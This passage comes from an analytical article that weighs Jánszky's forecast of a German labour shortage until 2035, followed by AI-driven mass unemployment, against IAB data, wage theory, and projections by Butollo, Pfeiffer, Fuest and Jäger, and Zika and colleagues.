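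The IAB gives two reasons for the fall in self-employment, and both count against Jánszky's argument. Self-employment offers little social protection, which puts people off in uncertain times. Most founders are also younger people, so a country with fewer young people has fewer founders. Jánszky had expected the same demographic change to double the share of the self-employed. The weak economy cannot fully explain why his forecast was wrong, because self-employment also fell by about 80,000 in 2022, when vacancies were at their peak.

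According to the Federal Statistical Office, well under 10 percent of employees aged 25 and over have been on fixed-term contracts in recent years, whereas Jánszky forecast up to 40 percent of the working population. Permanent employment is still the norm, and its share is far above the 30 to 40 percent to which he thought long-term employment would fall. A permanent contract does not prove that someone will stay for long, but departures have fallen since 2022, which also counts against a workforce that moves from project to project.

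### The retirement wave still to come

Jánszky's case is stronger if 2025 is treated as too early a date. The boomers' retirement is well under way, according to *Die Zahl der Erwerbspersonen sinkt* (2026) from iwd, the German Economic Institute's information service, but it is far from over. Of the sixteen large cohorts, born from 1954 to 1969, ten had yet to reach the regular retirement age at the end of 2025, though some of their members had retired early. The largest cohort, born in 1964, turns 67 in 2031.

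In a survey by the IAB (2025), 64 percent of firms expected trouble finding skilled workers in the next two years, up from 25 percent in 2010. The figure was 74 percent in construction and 69 percent in the group that includes health, social work, education and public administration. Only 5 percent of all firms expected to have too many staff. Even in manufacturing, which was already losing jobs, 70 percent expected trouble finding skilled workers and 8 percent expected to have too many staff.

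These answers are expectations, and a firm that expects trouble hiring may still find someone. Fitzenberger and colleagues report that 57 percent of the firms that filled a skilled post in the first half of 2024 had compromised on their original requirements. About a quarter accepted different qualifications, and a similar share adjusted pay. Firms still left 41 percent of their skilled posts unfilled in 2024, almost the same share as a year earlier, although the recession had reduced the number of vacancies.

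Headcounts also overstate the supply of labour. About 1.5 percent more people had work in 2025 than in 2019, but together they worked 1.4 percent fewer hours. More part-time work and more recorded sick leave contributed.

The labour force has now begun to shrink. In September the IAB (2026) expected the potential labour force to fall by 70,000 in 2026, the first decline apart from a small dip in 2020. It expected employment to fall by 210,000 even though the economy was growing by 1.2 percent. The smaller labour force can account for at most a third of that fall, and unemployment was still rising, so weak demand for workers remained the larger problem in 2026. Germany now depends on immigration to keep the decline in its labour force small. In March the IAB had expected the potential labour force to shrink by 40,000 in 2026, but without the 170,000 workers it expected immigration to add,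 the decline would have been about 210,000.

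## What economists and sociologists expect instead

The German labour force began to shrink in 2026, so the shortage that Jánszky expects before 2035 may only now be starting. Economists and sociologists who study the same trends tend to accept only half of his forecast. Some expect a shortage but no mass unemployment after it, while others think AI could put people out of work well before 2035, starting with the youngest.

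### A shortage that does not end

Florian Butollo, a sociologist in Frankfurt, agrees with Jánszky about the coming years but not about what follows. He expects German employers to be short of workers for decades, and he thinks automation is one of the reasons. Butollo (2026), in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* ("Labour, the scarce good"), begins with lorry drivers. Germany lacks about 80,000 of them, although a widely read study predicted that driverless lorries would soon replace them. Forecasts put the staff shortage in public administration at more than 200,000 by 2030, even though AI is supposed to take over its clerical work. Butollo also cites an international study which found that employment had grown by 6 percent in occupations that researchers had rated as highly automatable ten years earlier.

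Butollo explains this with an idea from environmental research. When cars use less petrol per kilometre, people drive more, so the country saves less petrol than engineers expected. Researchers call the difference a rebound effect. Butollo thinks labour-saving technology has rebound effects too. Companies make more complicated products, with longer supply chains and more services attached. People have to install the new technology, adapt it and look after its data. A society that is ageing and giving up fossil fuels also needs more carers and solar panel installers.

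Old people would need care with or without automation, so the demand for carers is the most dependable part of Jánszky's argument, though it is not really a rebound. The rest depends on people doing the new work. If AI can also look after the data and manage the supply chain, products can become more complicated without creating jobs.

Butollo rejects the usual reassurance that new work has always appeared, because it does not explain why. His own explanation gives reasons for new work but does not show that there will be enough of it, since the definition of a rebound he borrows includes an effect that cancels only a tenth of the work saved. Like the reassurance he rejects, his claim that new work outweighs the work saved relies on history, and Jánszky predicts a break with that history. In a conference talk, *Automation, labour shortages and social conflict*, Butollo (2026) argued that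 people do single tasks faster with AI but that a job is more than the sum of its tasks. He saw no evidence that AI had reduced the burden of work.

Jánszky acknowledges the crisis in German industry, which by his figures has lost more than 10,000 jobs a month since early 2024. Even if total employment falls in the coming decades, he expects the supply of workers to fall further. For 2026, however, the IAB expected the opposite, with employment falling faster than the potential labour force. A single year in a weak economy is little evidence about what will happen over decades.

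Butollo and Jánszky both favour shorter working hours. Jánszky wants to use them to share out work when it is scarce. Butollo wants to relieve overworked staff, since he expects overwork in understaffed jobs to become a central conflict between employers and employees. Shorter hours would make a labour shortage worse at first, unless they drew enough people back into jobs they had left. Butollo would also move labour out of work of doubtful use and into essential services.

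### Spare translators and missing nurses

Even if AI replaced millions of workers, they might not be in the occupations where Germany has shortages. In *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?* ("With AI magic against the skills shortage?", 2026), Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of technology at Erlangen-Nuremberg, writes that predictions about ageing in recent decades were largely right, while those about digitisation mostly failed. In the 2010s the media reported that machines could take over half of all jobs in the United States and up to 80 percent of manufacturing tasks in Germany. Pfeiffer says German factory jobs are now disappearing mainly because companies move production elsewhere. The shortages are in care, construction, hospitality and the trades. She does not expect AI to put compression stockings on patients, carry drinks through a crowded bar or wire an old building any time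 soon.

Current use of AI fits her argument. Mönnig, Zika and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence* that, according to official figures, about one in four German companies uses AI, mainly for text, speech and images and less often for moving machines. But that share had risen by 14 percentage points in two years, so the figures are a poor guide to 2035.

AI can also save nurses time without caring for patients itself. If documentation takes a fifth of a nurse's shift and AI halves it, eight nurses would have as much time for patients as nine have now. Pfeiffer accepts that AI can help with documentation, but she points out that it also creates work, because somebody has to clean the data, connect the systems, train the staff and check the results. That work would reduce the time saved. She is less convincing when she calls AI "automated statistics" that will always make mistakes.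 Even if AI makes mistakes, an employer needs fewer people once checking its work takes less time than doing the work. Pfeiffer herself observes that junior software developers suddenly can't find jobs.

At a Bundesbank symposium in May 2026, Fabian Braesemann of the Oxford Internet Institute asked whether AI would close the demographic gap and answered that nobody can predict this exactly (Braesemann 2026, *Demografie & Fachkräftemangel*). Part of his evidence comes from a large online platform for freelancers. Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) report in *Resilienz statt Reskilling* that after ChatGPT appeared, demand on the platform for work that AI can do directly, such as simple web texts and translations, fell by 20 to 50 percent. Demand for machine-learning programmers rose by about a quarter, and demand for developers of AI chatbots tripled. Among freelancers whose skills complement AI,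 specialists gained most and beginners found fewer opportunities.

Clients can drop a freelancer overnight, so these percentages would be far too high for German employees with permanent contracts. The more important finding is that AI reduced demand for translators and increased it for programmers, and neither group can staff a hospital ward without years of retraining. Teutloff and Braesemann consider it misguided to estimate how many million jobs AI will destroy, since demography, migration and the shift to clean energy change the labour market at the same time. That is a fair warning about Jánszky's sum, but without some estimate nobody can judge whether mass unemployment is a serious risk.

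AI could also reduce a shortage without removing any jobs. Teutloff and Braesemann describe a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over the easy parts of an occupation, the remaining work demands more skill, fewer people can do it and wages tend to rise. If software takes over the hard parts, more people qualify and wages come under pressure. Most vacancies in Germany require training that many unemployed people lack, so AI that handled the hard parts would help them get these jobs. The only effect of AI that Jánszky includes in his calculation is the elimination of jobs.

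### What higher wages would do to the gap

Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, and the economist Simon Jäger treat the labour shortage as a question of price. In APuZ (2024), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, they distinguish scarcity from shortage. Workers are scarce if there are few of them, but there is a shortage only if employers willing to pay the going wage cannot find anyone. When wages rise, some employers give up or automate jobs that are no longer worth the cost, and some people who were at home or working part-time decide to work more. Once wages have risen far enough, every employer willing to pay them can find staff, even though workers are still scarce.

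German real wages fell by 3.1 percent in 2022, the year vacancies peaked, and stagnated in 2023, whereas a severe labour shortage would be expected to raise them. Fuest and Jäger note that energy prices were an important cause of the fall. Even so, nearly 40 percent of companies complained of a skills shortage in early 2024, when labour had become cheaper in real terms.

Critics such as the economist Bert Rürup object that the labour market does not work like a textbook market. Fuest and Jäger agree, but they think this strengthens their case. Many employees do not know what other firms pay or cannot easily move, so employers can pay them less than they produce. An engineer may stay with a supplier of combustion engines even though she would be more productive at an electric-vehicle start-up. More competition for staff would raise her pay and the economy's output. Fuest and Jäger cite the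 United States, where many people changed jobs or moved during the pandemic, wages rose most at the bottom, and inequality fell.

This is a serious problem for Jánszky's formula, gap = *R* − *A* − *U* − *M* − *P*. Higher wages would increase automation (*A*), attract more unemployed people (*U*) and immigrants (*M*), and lengthen part-timers' hours (*P*). They would also reduce the number of jobs employers want to fill, which he assumes is constant.

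A gap of millions of workers could lead to rising pay instead of unfilled jobs. A gap of 5.5 million is about 12 percent of Germany's 46 million jobs. If each 1 percent rise in real wages reduced the demand for labour by 0.5 percent and increased the supply by 0.2 percent, real wages would have to rise by about 17 percent to close the gap, or 1.6 percent a year for ten years. If employers and workers responded only half as strongly, the rise would have to be about 34 percent, or 3 percent a year. These responses are assumed, not estimated. Higher wages would also give companies another reason to buy AI, so a real shortage could bring forward the job losses that Jánszky expects from 2035.

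Higher wages are least likely to solve the problem in care and childcare, where pay depends on political decisions. If private companies raise wages and the state does not, nurses may leave for better-paid work. Fuest and Jäger reply that the government should then pay nurses more, and they cite research suggesting that many would work longer hours or return to the profession. Taxpayers and care insurance would have to pay for this. Training enough new nurses would also take years, whatever they earned.

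### Beginners lose work first

Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist in Lucerne, is more pessimistic than Jánszky. In November 2025 he told the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* that 50 to 70 percent of today's schoolchildren would later have no job. The University of Lucerne's *Between 50 and 70 percent of today's schoolchildren...* (2025) gives his reasoning. He thinks that, unlike in earlier industrial revolutions, economies will grow while using less human labour. He doubts that anyone will still pay for human labour, even if machines do the work less well.

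Germany has roughly 700,000 children in each of twelve school years, so his percentages would mean about 4.2 to 5.9 million people. That is close to the number of workers Jánszky says employers will lack, but "later on" is vague, since a child aged six in 2025 will not turn 67 until 2086. Price is also not the only factor, as Klarna found when its cheap customer service turned out to be worse.

Data on young workers offer better evidence. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to study occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Teutloff and Braesemann report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the general trend. Demand for experienced workers held steady or grew. Another US study of CVs and job advertisements from 2015 to 2025 found that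 young people's chances of being hired had clearly declined at companies that had introduced AI tools.

Similar results for Germany followed in the autumn of 2026. In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, an article for the IAB, Ketheeswaran (2026) found no general fall in employment because of AI, but a negative effect for younger people that was growing, though still small for the economy as a whole. In November, the ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an early indicator of AI's effects, which shows employment of young entrants falling in highly exposed occupations while employment overall remains stable. Fuest said that he saw no broad job losses from AI so far, but that people starting their careers were the first to feel the change.

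AI may not explain all of this. A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss staff, so beginners suffer in any downturn. In a briefing on AI and deskilling, Austria's parliament points out that the IT industry is cutting jobs after years of heavy hiring and in a weak economy. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations controls for the general downturn, but not fully for a slump specific to IT.

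These findings cast doubt on Jánszky's timetable. He says more than twice as many people retire each year as start work, so young people should be in great demand until 2035. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, their prospects are already getting worse. He could answer that AI is filling gaps, since a firm that replaces a retiring clerk with software puts nobody out of work. That would be a good answer if the young person who would have got the job easily found another. Companies that train few beginners now could also lack experienced staff in 2035.

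### Projections to 2035 and 2040

The size of the German workforce in 2035 depends heavily on immigration. In the same issue of APuZ, Bernd Fitzenberger, Karolin Hiesinger and Julia Holleitner of the IAB start from a potential labour force of 47.4 million in 2020. With no migration and unchanged participation, it would lose more than 7 million people by 2035. Even if a larger share of the population worked, it would lose almost 4.5 million. Jánszky's forecast of five to six million unfilled jobs falls between these figures and so resembles a calculation for a Germany without immigration, although it covers a shorter period.

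Net immigration of about 400,000 people a year would keep the labour force constant. Because many people also leave, this would take 1.79 million arrivals a year. Net immigration has averaged more than 400,000 a year since 2015, but wars accounted for much of it. Butollo doubts that Germany can count on such numbers, because governments are restricting migration and southern and eastern Europe are also short of workers.

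According to a June 2026 projection, the number of employees with social insurance in Germany will stagnate until 2035. Marion Eberlein (2026) presents it in *Wie sich Deutschlands Branchenlandkarte bis zum Jahr 2035 verschiebt* for the BVR, the association of German cooperative banks, which commissioned it from the research firm IW Consult. In the projection, the working-age population shrinks, while the share of people in work keeps rising, though more slowly than before. Employment grows by around 10 percent in some districts and falls by more than 15 percent in others. Industry loses jobs, while health, care and IT gain importance.

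This supports Jánszky's claim that demography will hold back employment until 2035, but stagnating employment is not the same as millions of unfilled jobs. The projection is also weak evidence against mass unemployment, because IW Consult measured how digitisation and other trends affected employment from 2008 to 2024 and extended those trends in a straight line. ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those years, so the method would not capture any sharp acceleration caused by AI. The projection also ends in the year Jánszky expects unemployment to start rising sharply.

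Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, examine AI and demography together. In their reference scenario, 4.0 million jobs disappear and 3.1 million new ones arise between 2023 and 2040. That leaves 0.9 million fewer people in work, mainly because the workforce shrinks. They then add assumptions about AI, because the technology is too new for its effects to be estimated from past data. They assume that AI spreads through 43 of 63 industries at different speeds. Over fifteen years, it saves the most affected industries up to 15 percent of their materials and raises demand for their output by up to 25 percent through new products and services. They also assume that companies spend almost €200 billion on data centres.

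Under these assumptions, the economy grows 0.8 percentage points faster each year than in the reference scenario. After fifteen years, there are about 790,000 jobs that would not exist in that scenario, and about as many others have disappeared. IT services gain 110,000 jobs, while business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, lose 120,000. Highly qualified experts lose the most in the long run, unlike in earlier waves of automation. Health care employs fewer people than it otherwise would, but Zika and colleagues think this could ease its staff shortage.

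The table shows their result next to the job losses in the earlier illustration of Jánszky's forecast, in which AI ends the labour shortage in 2035 and mass unemployment follows.

| Approximate year | Net jobs lost to AI, Zika and colleagues (millions) | Net jobs lost to AI, illustration of Jánszky's forecast (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2035 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| 2040 | about 0 | 12.0 |

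Zika and colleagues write that upheavals on the scale they assume will only begin to show in ten years, because most industries change slowly. Jánszky expects millions of people to lose their jobs at that point, but in Zika and colleagues' scenario many people change jobs instead. Their result is balanced partly because they chose their assumptions in the light of past experience, in which machines rarely replaced all the work they could and total employment often grew. The scenario therefore cannot test Jánszky's expectation that AI will be different.

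The result also depends on the extra growth. Zika and colleagues warn that if German companies fail to develop new AI products or fall behind foreign competitors, the effect on employment will be clearly more negative throughout the fifteen years. The Österreichisches Parlament, however, sees no such acceleration in growth at present and therefore considers job losses likely in the near future.
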